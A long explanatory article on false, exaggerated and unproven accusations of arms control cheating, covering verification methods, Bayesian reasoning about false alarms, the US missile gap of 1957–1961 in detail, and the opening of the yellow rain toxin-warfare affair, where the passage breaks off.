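# False and exaggerated accusations of arms control cheating and their consequences

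## How an accusation of treaty cheating can be wrong

In arms control, states agree, by formal treaty or informal arrangement, to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), supporters value these agreements for openness, easier military planning and protection against surprise, while critics think they restrain the United States more than its adversaries. Each side has to judge whether the other is keeping the agreement. Governments have overlooked real cheating, and they have also accused states of cheating on evidence that later proved unsound, most disastrously before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

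### What counts as a violation

A violation is an act, or a failure to act, that breaks a binding obligation. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses the word only for legally binding agreements and calls a broken political promise "non-adherence." The department records a "compliance concern" when it has reason to believe that a state may have broken a rule but uncertainty remains about the facts or the law. Legal uncertainty matters because two governments can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the treaty forbids it.

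Most of the later cases involve a few obligations. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans using chemical and biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making and keeping germ and toxin weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, bans them altogether. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN Security Council resolutions required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors check.

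The missile gap of 1957–1961 fits none of these. Many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was secretly building far more long-range missiles than the United States. No treaty limited such missiles before 1972, so the Soviet Union would not have been cheating even if they had been right. The episode belongs with the others because the reasoning was the same: observers who could not see into a closed country assumed that it was hiding an arsenal, and their government built up its own weapons in response.

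### How states look for cheating

States watch each other by "national technical means", which are satellites, seismic stations and other monitoring that a state runs from outside the other's territory. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the phrase first appeared in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, and became standard in US–Soviet agreements. For nuclear tests, the National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) covers seismic sensors, detectors for radioactive debris, and stations that detect the sound of explosions in the ocean and the air.

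Many treaties also require each state to declare what it holds and where, and inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, makes routine visits, some unannounced. It can also ask for a special inspection when a state's explanations do not satisfy it. Some other agreements allow a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspect site at another party's request.

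On-site inspectors can settle questions that satellites cannot. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector that experts built to tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

Sometimes, though, even good measurements cannot rule out theft. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, can never account for all its plutonium exactly. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, estimated the unexplained difference at roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through. For a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, the difference is between half and all of a "significant quantity". That is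 8 kilograms of plutonium, an amount from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. A state could therefore take about a bomb's worth in a year with little risk of detection "absent an informer", as Cochran put it. But an honest plant with inaccurate measurements can show the same shortfall as a plant from which plutonium has been taken.

### The US compliance reports

Much of the public record of accusations comes from the reports that the US government has sent to Congress since 1984 on whether states keep their arms control obligations. US law now requires the president to submit one every year. The State Department writes the report using evidence from the intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence must concur, and the department consults the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Ford (2020) traced the history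 of the series in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* while he was the assistant secretary of state in charge of it. The early editions covered only the Soviet Union, and the 1985 edition listed nine alleged violations. The reports began to cover other countries after a 1994 statute.

The US State Department's compliance reports accuse other countries of violating treaties to which the United States is itself a party. In the 2025 edition, the department found that the United States had complied with all its own obligations. It puts some findings only in secret annexes, so outsiders often cannot test them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the 2020 edition for offering little evidence for its charges. Still, the department does not treat every doubt as a violation. In 2025 it concluded that the evidence did not show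 that Burma had violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it remained concerned about Burma's silence on past nuclear work.

The series has a mixed record. It included a charge against a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which, according to Ford, the Soviet foreign minister later conceded was "a clear violation" of the ABM Treaty. Three editions from the 1980s also included the suspicion that Soviet nuclear tests had broken the 150-kiloton limit. Ford, who was unsympathetic to Moscow, wrote that joint US–Soviet experiments later showed that the Soviets had not been cheating.

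### Four kinds of bad accusation

An accusation is *mistaken* when the accuser honestly misreads innocent evidence as a sign of cheating. The US charge that Russia exploded a small nuclear device on 16 August 1997 may be an example. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, calls the charge false and says the CIA played a major role in it.

An *exaggerated* accusation starts from something real, such as an odd signal or a minor breach, but the accuser claims more certainty or more cheating than the evidence supports. The accused may still have cheated on a smaller scale. Accusers can also exaggerate how hard it is to monitor compliance. If nobody can verify compliance, a suspicion of cheating is impossible to dispel. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the US–Soviet talks on test limits between 1982 and 1990, argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the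 uncertainties in American monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw in seismic verification.

An accusation is *unproven* when the available evidence neither confirms nor refutes it. One example is the US claim in February 2026 that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes this as the first direct US accusation that China had breached its test-ban obligations, whereas the 2019 compliance report had raised only "concerns". New evidence could still confirm or refute the charge.

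An accusation is *knowingly false* when the accuser does not believe it. This is the hardest kind for outsiders to establish, because it depends on what officials privately thought, yet accused governments allege it freely. China's ambassador in Geneva called the 2026 charge "merely a pretext" for new American tests, according to WSOC-TV's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*. Guilty and innocent states would both be expected to issue such a denial, so it is almost no evidence either way. The kinds of wrong accusation also overlap in practice. An analyst may make an honest mistake that a minister then exaggerates, and by the time the public hears the charge, it is hard to classify.

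### False alarms and missed violations

A false alarm is a finding that a state cheated when it was complying. The opposite error is a missed violation, and the US reports for 2010 to 2013 seem to contain one. They recorded no problems under the INF Treaty, but the United States later said that Russia had begun flight-testing a banned missile in 2008.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines the false alarm probability as the chance that statistical analysis shows material missing when nobody has diverted any. The agency generally sets this low, for instance at 1 percent, to limit the number of false anomalies its staff must investigate. It commonly aims for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the level of verification it has chosen. Cochran gives a figure of 2,363 inspections for 2003. If each had involved one such test with no material missing, a 1 percent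 false alarm probability would have produced about 24 false anomalies.

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on the prior, which is how likely the observer thought cheating was before the new evidence came in. Suppose that one state in ten cheats, and that a monitoring system flags 90 percent of cheaters and 5 percent of compliant states. Out of 1,000 states, 100 cheat and the system flags 90 of them. The other 900 comply, and the system flags 45 of those. So 90 of the 135 flagged states, or about 67 percent, are cheating, and one accusation in three is wrong. The error rate among accusations is this high, even though the system flags only one compliant state in twenty, because compliant states outnumber cheaters nine to one.

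Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer by a shorter route. One multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the state cheated than if it complied:

(1/9) × (0.90/0.05) = (1/9) × 18 = 2

Odds of two to one correspond to a probability of 67 percent. The absence of a flag is also evidence of compliance, but not proof, since 10 of the 865 unflagged states are cheating.

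An accuser who dislikes being wrong one time in three can demand stronger evidence before speaking, but with the same instruments, more cheaters will then go unaccused. Suppose the system produces a single score for each state, such as the amount of plutonium missing from its books. Scores for honest states scatter around zero, scores for cheaters scatter around some higher value, and the two bell curves overlap. The accuser chooses a cut-off and flags every state above it. In the table below, the centres of the curves are 2.93 standard deviations apart, which gives the 90 and 5 percent in the example.

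| Cut-off | Compliant states flagged | Cheaters missed | Share of accusations that are wrong, if 10% cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 27% | 11% |
| Middle | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Low | 20% | 2% | 65% |

Changing the cut-off cannot reduce both false alarms and missed violations at once. Reducing both requires better evidence, such as inspectors gained when they could count neutrons instead of looking at the outside of a missile. If a second system of the same quality were truly independent of the first, a flag from it as well would raise the odds of a violation from 2:1 to 36:1, or 97 percent. Agreement between two agencies adds much less when both rely on the same informant.

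The IAEA can calculate a false alarm rate for its nuclear material accounts because it can estimate the error in its measurements. I know of no comparable figure for refugee testimony or for a satellite photograph of an unexplained building. An analyst who has to guess the rate will probably rely on what he already believes.

Disagreement about the prior probability of cheating matters at least as much. After the same flag from the same system, an observer who started at 1 percent ends at 15 percent, and one who started at 50 percent ends at 95 percent. The history supports more than one starting point. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only one state allegation of secret, serious cheating across the three US–Russian nuclear treaties with extensive monitoring (INF, START I and New START). That count can include only cheating that somebody noticed.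 Ford, who looked at a wider set of agreements, called Moscow's compliance "frequently quite problematic" and worst when relations were hostile, but as of 2020 he too found that Russia had consistently kept its strategic arms treaties. The prior also depends on the monitoring, because good monitoring deters some cheats, an effect the game theorist Barry O'Neill included in a model of verification.

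### What each error costs

If a state cheats and no one responds, it gains weapons or knowledge that its rivals have given up. RFE/RL's *State Department: No 'Gentleman's Agreement'* (2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, as saying that the United States puts itself at "an intolerable disadvantage" if its adversaries test and it does not. Cochran notes that the world learned only at the end of the Gulf War how far Iraq had gone in its secret pursuit of nuclear weapons. The IAEA estimates that a state with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal could turn it into weapon components in seven to ten days, so a correct finding of cheating a month later may be of little use.

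A wrongly accused state may suffer sanctions or attack for something it did not do, and it can hardly prove that a hidden weapon does not exist. It also has less reason to comply if it expects punishment either way. The accuser can be harmed too. It may abandon an agreement that was working, or spend heavily against a threat that did not exist and provoke its rival into a real build-up. When it later makes a true accusation, fewer governments will believe it.

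In the worked example, where the probability of a violation is 67 percent, a government that stays silent has a two-in-three chance of leaving a violation unanswered, and one that accuses has a one-in-three chance of wronging an honest state. The government should accuse if it thinks the two errors are equally bad, but hold back if it thinks a wrong accusation is more than twice as bad as an unanswered violation.

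A government that suspects cheating can also take a middle course, such as asking the suspect privately or requesting an inspection. The State Department says that it tries to resolve concerns through diplomacy whenever possible. This produces better evidence but takes time, which a real cheat can use to continue the violation. American officials first raised the forbidden missile with Russia in May 2013. Russia denied any violation and, according to Ford, went on to test the missile, manufacture it at full scale and deploy several battalions.

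## The missile gap, 1957–1961

The belief in a missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. American analysts had forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 long-range bombers by 1961, partly because Soviet pilots at a 1955 air show repeatedly flew the same few aircraft past foreign observers. CIA economists then showed that Soviet factories could not be building nearly that many. In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan recalled that analysts explained the missing bombers by supposing that Moscow had turned to missiles, and that they kept the figure of 500.

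The new weapon was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States. There was no defence against it. The Soviet Union announced a successful test in August 1957 and launched the first two artificial satellites in October and November. The United States relied for retaliation on the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, which stood on unprotected airfields. A few hundred Soviet ICBMs might destroy most of them on the ground. The danger would be greatest around 1961, before the United States had many missiles in hardened sites.

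### The estimates year by year

The US intelligence agencies recorded their agreed judgements, and any dissents, in National Intelligence Estimates. Before the Soviet satellite launches, they had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961. In December 1957 they brought the date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). The full estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), was based on four launches from the new test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, two of which had put the satellites into orbit. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence thought the other two had been trials for the satellite launches and that the real ICBM test programme had not yet begun.

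The table shows the forecasts from that point on. The August 1960 figures come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June 1961 figures and the final count come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal history by two CIA analysts, Parkinson and Potter, from the early 1970s.

| Date of estimate | Main estimate of Soviet ICBMs | Air Force figure, where different |
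|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1958 to mid-1959; capacity for 500 two or three years later | |
| August 1958 | 10 in 1959; capacity for 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 | |
| February 1960 | 140–200 in mid-1961; 350–450 in mid-1963 | 185 in mid-1961; 640 in mid-1963 |
| August 1960 (CIA view) | 150 in mid-1961; 400 in mid-1963 | 200 in mid-1961; 700 in mid-1963 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 in mid-1961; 150–300 in mid-1963 | At least 120 in mid-1961; 550 in mid-1963 |
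| September 1961 | 10–25 at the time; 75–125 in mid-1963 | About 50 in mid-1961; about 250 in mid-1963 |
| Count now accepted | 4 in mid-1961; 91 in mid-1963 | |

From 1960 on, the figures are for missiles on launchers. The main forecast for mid-1963 was several times too high in 1960 but right by September 1961.

### Why the forecasts were too high

In 1957 and 1958, US intelligence analysts estimated how many ICBMs Soviet industry could build. They defined 10 ICBMs as a "first operational capability" and 500 as a "substantial" one, called both definitions arbitrary, and judged that the Soviet Union could go from 10 to 500 in two or three years. In a footnote to the August 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (Office of the Historian), they warned that the numbers did not represent "probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". They also admitted that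 they had no direct evidence of preparations for production or deployment.

The estimates were secret, but their general conclusions and some of their figures reached the press and Congress. Howard Stoertz, a CIA officer who had helped write many of them, reviewed the affair for the agency's leaders in 1968, in a paper included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). He attributed the alarm partly to public comparisons between the number of missiles the Soviet Union was thought able to build and the number the United States planned to build. Such comparisons tend to exaggerate the Soviet side because countries rarely plan to build as much as they can.

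In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. His explanation made the dispute worse, and a week later Senator Lyndon Johnson's committees asked Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, why the basis of the estimates had changed. Dulles replied that new evidence had also contributed to the change, but the senators were sceptical.

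The new method was only a partial improvement. In the February 1960 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), analysts calculated that Soviet planners would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to be very sure of crippling the American bomber bases in mid-1961. The analysts saw no sign of the crash programme this would have required, so they settled on 140 to 200. Parkinson and Potter note that the low end of the forecast matched the output of one missile plant and the high end the output of two. The analysts were therefore still using Soviet capacity in their forecast, and had added a guess about Soviet motives.

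All these forecasts assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy in quantity the missile it was testing, which the Americans called the SS-6. It was a good rocket but impractical as a weapon because it weighed about 500,000 pounds, burned a supercooled fuel that could not be left in it for long, and needed massive launch sites served by rail. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The continued testing of the SS-6 looked like preparation for mass deployment, and Parkinson and Potter call this the strongest evidence available at the time. But the rocket also launched the Soviet space missions, so testing would have continued whether or not the Soviet Union planned to deploy it in quantity.

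The Hyland Panel, a group of outside experts who advised the CIA on missiles, had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test launches between November 1958 and July 1959, but when it met in August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" rather than hurried, but still thought that the Soviet Union could have as many as 400 to 500 missiles in service by late 1962.

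### Searching for missiles that were not there

US analysts knew far more about the Soviet ICBM's capabilities than about how many had been built and deployed. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates, drafted a note in February 1961 for use in briefing Congress. He thought the agencies had detected virtually every successful launch, so they were on "reasonably firm ground" about the missile's range and performance. He described the evidence on production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but he felt the threat was so grave that the agencies had no choice.

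During most of the 1950s Western agencies had no secret sources with access to the Soviet missile programme. The U-2 spy plane photographed the test ranges from 1957, but its flights never covered most of the places where missiles might be deployed. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers on a U-2 flight to look for missile sites. His route included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, both of which later proved to be missile complexes.

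In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed one, the Tyuratam test range, rated four as possible and twelve as undetermined, and judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require many factories and hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, but nobody had seen anything like this.

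Air Force intelligence believed that the missiles existed and that the search had missed them. Inlow and his colleague Edward Proctor found it hard to see how so large an effort could leave no trace, though they conceded that much of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed. According to Stoertz, the estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not show a lack of deployment. That was logically correct, but how much a failed search counts depends on how likely it was to succeed, which the agencies did not know. Finding nothing cuts the odds of a large missile force by only a fifth if the search had a 20 percent chance of spotting one, but by a factor of twenty if the chance was 95 percent.

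### Khrushchev's claims and the services' interests

In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, supplied some of the missing evidence by announcing that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Inlow and Proctor accepted this as fact in a paper that June. In the 1960 edition of the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, they and their colleagues reported finding no operational unit or launch site beyond the test range. They still believed that series production had begun, partly because the faster rate of test firings since early 1959 made Khrushchev's claim credible.

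Analysts had some reason to take Soviet announcements seriously. In December 1957 they noted that earlier announcements of this kind had generally been based on real performance, and the August 1957 announcement of a successful test was true. But other analysts, writing for the CIA (1958), described the ICBM threat up to November 1958 as "largely psychological", though they expected the Soviet Union to have about ten usable missiles during 1959.

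Khrushchev's boasts were poor evidence of Soviet strength or weakness, because he would have boasted in either case. The historian Timothy Naftali, who has worked with the Soviet records, said on a panel at the JFK Library that Khrushchev was bluffing because he knew he was behind and feared that the United States would exploit it. Game theorists have since modelled states that gain from such ambiguity. Khrushchev may also have known what the Americans believed. John Prados, another historian on the panel, said that Moscow had recruited William Whalen, a US Army colonel with access to the estimates. Naftali thought Khrushchev did not understand that his bluff encouraged the Americans to build missiles and so put him further behind.

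The armed services also had something to gain from their estimates. The Air Force, which operated the bombers and land-based ICBMs, consistently gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy gave the lowest, and Kaplan argued that they had motives too, since the Army would get no money from a long-range missile race and many in the Navy disliked nuclear weapons. Prados reported that Stoertz instead thought the older services took a more mature view, an explanation Kaplan called "kind of nonsense".

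The Army and Navy came closest to the correct number of Soviet ICBMs. In August 1960 they forecast 50 for mid-1961, when the CIA forecast 150, and in June 1961 they said "a few", which was correct. Kaplan said that officials gave their figures little weight because they suspected an ulterior motive. Discounting an interested party's estimate is sensible if one also has independent evidence, but the officials lacked it and discounted the best estimate they had. The Army and Navy were not consistently right, however. In February 1960 they too had expected about 140.

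### How the agencies found their mistake

In February 1958 Eisenhower had approved Corona, a CIA programme of photographic satellites. After a long run of failures, a satellite launched in August 1960 returned usable film of the Soviet Union. According to Bird and Bird, it yielded more usable coverage of the country than all 24 U-2 flights. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered places that no aircraft had reached. A mission in December 1960 photographed Plesetsk, the only place outside the test range where the Soviet Union deployed the SS-6.

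Two other developments weakened the belief in a large Soviet ICBM force. In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces. American analysts pieced the event together over the following months, and two test launches in early 1961 confirmed that a successor to the SS-6 was in development. Then in April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American handlers that the large ICBM force was a hoax. Parkinson and Potter write that his word alone was not enough. The June 1961 estimate of Soviet ICBMs came down only partway, and its drafters said they could not tell whether the Soviet Union had few missiles or had hidden them well.

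Satellite photographs from June and July settled the matter. The September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), reported three ICBM complexes under construction and a fourth possible one. The launch pads looked like one at Tyuratam that analysts thought was meant for the new, smaller missile. The most advanced complex, at Yur'ya, had been under construction since about autumn 1959 and would not be complete until early 1962. Analysts now knew what a Soviet missile site looked like and that it took about two years to build, so satellites would have many chances to photograph one before it could launch a missile. Many previously suspected sites turned out to have no missile complex.

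In September 1961 the agencies claimed good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely. That was enough to rule out a large force, although Bird and Bird say that only full coverage of every potential launch site could have proved that there was no widespread deployment. The agencies estimated that a typical complex held eight launchers, so 200 launchers would have meant about 25 complexes. If those were scattered at random, the chance that all 25 lay in the unseen half was one in 2²⁵, or about one in 33 million. Soviet planners did not choose sites at random, but the true chance could have been many times higher and still been negligible. For a force of 24 launchers, in three complexes, the same chance was one in eight. Half coverage could therefore disprove the missile gap without settling whether the Soviet Union had 10 launchers or 25, and the agencies' range reflected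 that uncertainty. The low end allowed for a few launchers at Tyuratam and perhaps Plesetsk, and the high end for a few operational complexes that nobody had found.

### The Air Force dissent of September 1961

The chief of Air Force intelligence rejected the new figure. He believed that the Soviet Union had about 50 operational launchers in mid-1961 and would have about 250 by mid-1963. He gave four reasons, one of which remains secret in the Office of the Historian's text of the estimate. The other three were that the Soviet Union was still test-firing the SS-6, that it could have adapted the new type of pad to take the older missile, and that its "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". He added that over 18 months had passed since the SS-6 became fit for deployment.

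The first two points show only that deployment was possible. The majority had considered the second point and thought it would require the Soviet Union to redesign much of the handling and fuelling equipment. The argument from foreign policy was the weakest, because Khrushchev's aggressive posture was part of his bluff. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 he behaved as if he had the missiles, and Air Force intelligence took this as a sign that he did.

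At eight launchers to a complex, a force of 50 would have filled about six complexes, and the chance that half coverage would miss all six was about one in 64. Finding none should by itself have reduced someone's confidence in such a force from 90 percent to about 12 percent. The Air Force lowered its estimate for mid-1961 from 200 in August 1960 to at least 120 in June 1961 and about 50 in September. But each estimate was still well above everyone else's, and the last was about twelve times the true number.

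Disagreement about Soviet aims probably explains more of this than stubbornness about photographs does. In February 1960 the Air Force had argued that the Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for a force that merely deterred attack. If that was true, a small force made no sense, and a failure to find missiles suggested a fault in the search. Kaplan said that CIA analysts were also reluctant at first to believe that there were only 40 or 50 missiles, because so few could not support a surprise attack, and almost everyone thought the Soviet Union was preparing to be able to make one.

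### Medium-range missiles and the British estimates

The agencies were much more accurate about missiles that could reach Europe but not the United States. In February 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles by mid-1961. In September 1961, using the new evidence, they estimated 250 to 300, most of them in the western Soviet Union within range of NATO targets. They had watched these weapons for years at the Kapustin Yar range, where the Soviet Union had fired at least 300 short- and medium-range missiles by the end of 1957. The Soviet Union was also deploying them in large numbers, so assuming rapid deployment did not make the estimates wrong.

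British intelligence had much the same raw material as the Americans and estimated the ICBM force more accurately, but its estimates of medium-range missiles were poor for most of the period. The difference came largely from the assumptions each side brought to thin evidence, though caution in both countries' agencies also played a part. Greater British analytical skill alone does not explain it, because that should have improved the medium-range estimates too.

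### What the error cost

John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. It suited his wider charge that the country had stagnated under Eisenhower. The Air Force leaked its estimates to sympathetic journalists such as Joseph Alsop, and Eisenhower could not explain why he doubted them without exposing secret reconnaissance. The gap's effect on the close 1960 election is hard to isolate, because voters could also point to the 1958 recession and to American rockets that blew up on the launch pad. Kaplan thinks that Kennedy believed the gap was real. Kennedy defended his position by saying that in an age of uncertainty he wanted to "err on the side of security".

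By about March 1961, Kaplan said, the new administration's senior officials understood that any gap favoured the United States. They still built 1,000 ICBMs, and a false belief they had already given up cannot directly explain that decision. Naftali said that Kennedy asked his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, why the country needed so many, and that the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk a Soviet build-up that would leave the United States behind four years later. The alarm of 1957 had also started or sped up about a dozen American strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird, and these already had money and supporters.

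Writers disagree about how much the missile gap itself caused. Stoertz held that the estimates "contributed to" the crisis "but they did not cause it", and blamed the shock of Soviet successes in space. He was a CIA officer writing a paper that the director might use with a new administration, so he had a reason to play down the agency's part. But the satellites would have frightened Americans whatever the agencies wrote. Kaplan thought the American build-up may have spurred the Soviet Union to match it, but acknowledged that others believe the Soviet Union would have built the missiles anyway. Penkovsky's warning in 1961 that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles gives the second view some support.

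Correcting the error also had consequences. Alsop, who had promoted the claim of a gap, reported the new numbers in the *Washington Post* four days after the September estimate. In October 1961 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was ahead. Naftali noted that the Kennedy brothers had a private channel to Khrushchev, and that nobody in the administration seems to have suggested using it. According to Soviet records he cited, Khrushchev told his colleagues after the speech that war was now possible and that the Americans would negotiate from strength, as he had. Naftali believes that Khrushchev then applied pressure around the world to deter an enemy that no longer feared his missiles, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

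Khrushchev later said that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba from an American invasion. The two motives are compatible, and the state of his forces fits Naftali's account. The Soviet Union had hardly any ICBMs but hundreds of medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. Yet Khrushchev already knew about that imbalance. He learned from the speech only that the Americans knew it too, and he might soon have found this out from Alsop's column or his own spies.

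## Yellow rain: the toxin warfare charge against the Soviet Union

On 13 September 1981, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, said in a speech in West Berlin that his government had "physical evidence" of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The Reagan administration claimed that Soviet-backed forces were spraying poison on villagers and guerrillas in Laos and Cambodia, and accused the Soviet Union of violating the Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention. Refugees said the poison was usually yellow and fell like rain, so the affair became known as "yellow rain". Most scientists now think the yellow material was the droppings of wild honeybees, but the US government has never withdrawn the charge.

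### Refugee reports and the search for a poison

The Hmong live in the highlands of southern China, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam. From 1960, the CIA secretly recruited many of them to fight communist forces in Laos. After the United States left Vietnam in 1975, these Hmong kept resisting the new Lao government. Their mountain stronghold at Phu Bia fell in 1978, and by 1983 tens of thousands of Hmong had fled to camps in Thailand.

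Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, trace the first official report of lethal gas attacks to a telegram from the US embassy in Bangkok on 2 September 1978. Three refugees had described deaths from gas that small aircraft delivered as "rocket-fired smoke" and "blue or yellow spray". The embassy cautioned that this was "raw information". In November the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia until Vietnam invaded that winter, began making similar claims about Vietnamese artillery.

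In June 1979 two American officials interviewed 22 Hmong refugees, and 19 said the poison was yellow. Two handed over leaves with yellow spots about three millimetres across. In October four US Army specialists interviewed 38 more refugees and brought back pieces of bark with similar spots. The Carter administration was already accusing the Soviet Union of chemical weapons use in August 1980, before Reagan took office (Hillmer and Yang, *Ignorance as Bias*, 2017).

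US government laboratories tested the samples for the standard chemical warfare agents and found none. But some investigators suspected a toxin because of the refugees' symptoms, which included skin irritation, dizziness, and bloody vomiting and diarrhoea. In 1981 Sharon Watson, an analyst at the US Army's medical intelligence agency, proposed trichothecenes, a family of toxins that certain moulds produce. Grain contaminated with these moulds had long poisoned people in the Soviet Union, and Soviet scientists had studied the toxins closely, so it was reasonable to ask whether the Soviet Union had made a weapon from them.

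### The announcement of September 1981

When Haig spoke in Berlin, his evidence for trichothecenes was one analysis of one sample of leaf and stem. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, traced the sample's history, partly from declassified government memoranda. In March 1981 a Thai army officer gave the American embassy some vegetation from a part of Cambodia where Khmer Rouge soldiers had reportedly fallen ill. The soldiers had drunk the local water and walked through an area that smelled of perfume, but had seen no spraying aircraft or chemical shells. A State Department doctor, Henry Wilde, examined patients there and attributed their illness to chronic malaria or other natural diseases, and possibly battle fatigue.

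The Army divided up the vegetation and gave Watson a portion, with a note that someone had seen "mold and other biological growth" on it. Moulds make trichothecenes, so this was a reason to suspect a natural source. In July she had the sample sent to a laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which reported finding trichothecenes. She told the intelligence agencies in a secret message on 17 August, and they began to discuss how to corroborate the result.

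On 31 August the office of Richard Burt, who directed the State Department's Bureau of Politico-Military Affairs, telephoned Watson and asked her to prepare the message for public release. According to her memorandum of the call, she and her colleagues thought the request "ill-advised" because nobody had confirmed the finding. They agreed because the caller told them the story "would break anyway with or without our permission". The same day Burt urged Haig to move quickly so that people would see the administration as "on top of" the news. On 3 September he advised Haig to keep the finding from the press for the moment, to avoid spoiling "our strategy for securing the maximum impact from this issue". Haig told President Reagan on 11 September that he would announce the finding in Berlin.

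The officials seem to have believed the result, but they exaggerated by presenting an unchecked finding as proof. Haig also said that the toxins were "not indigenous to the region", although scientists then knew little about toxin-producing moulds in the tropics. Robinson and his co-authors note that nobody had asked the president's science adviser, the Defense Department's science board or the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate the evidence. They add that trichothecenes were less lethal and harder to spread than familiar military poisons, so outsiders assumed that a government making such an odd claim must have strong evidence for it.

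### The toxin analyses

After the speech, Chester Mirocha's Minnesota laboratory reported trichothecenes in four more environmental samples (vegetation, powder or water) and in blood, urine or tissue from about 20 people. Joseph Rosen, a chemist at Rutgers University, reported them in a yellow powder that ABC News had obtained. Several governments then set up their own laboratories to check the findings.

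| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Samples with trichothecenes |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota and Rutgers | 6 | 5 |
| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 | 0 |
| Porton Down, Britain | about 50 | 0 |
| Swedish defence research institute | about 50 | 0 |

The university figures come from Robinson and colleagues, and the others from Meselson and Robinson. In the 1987 count, the government laboratories together had no positives in more than 100 samples. The number of university positives is slightly uncertain, because *Origin of Yellow Rain* (Ashton, Meselson, Robinson and colleagues, 1983) had earlier counted six.

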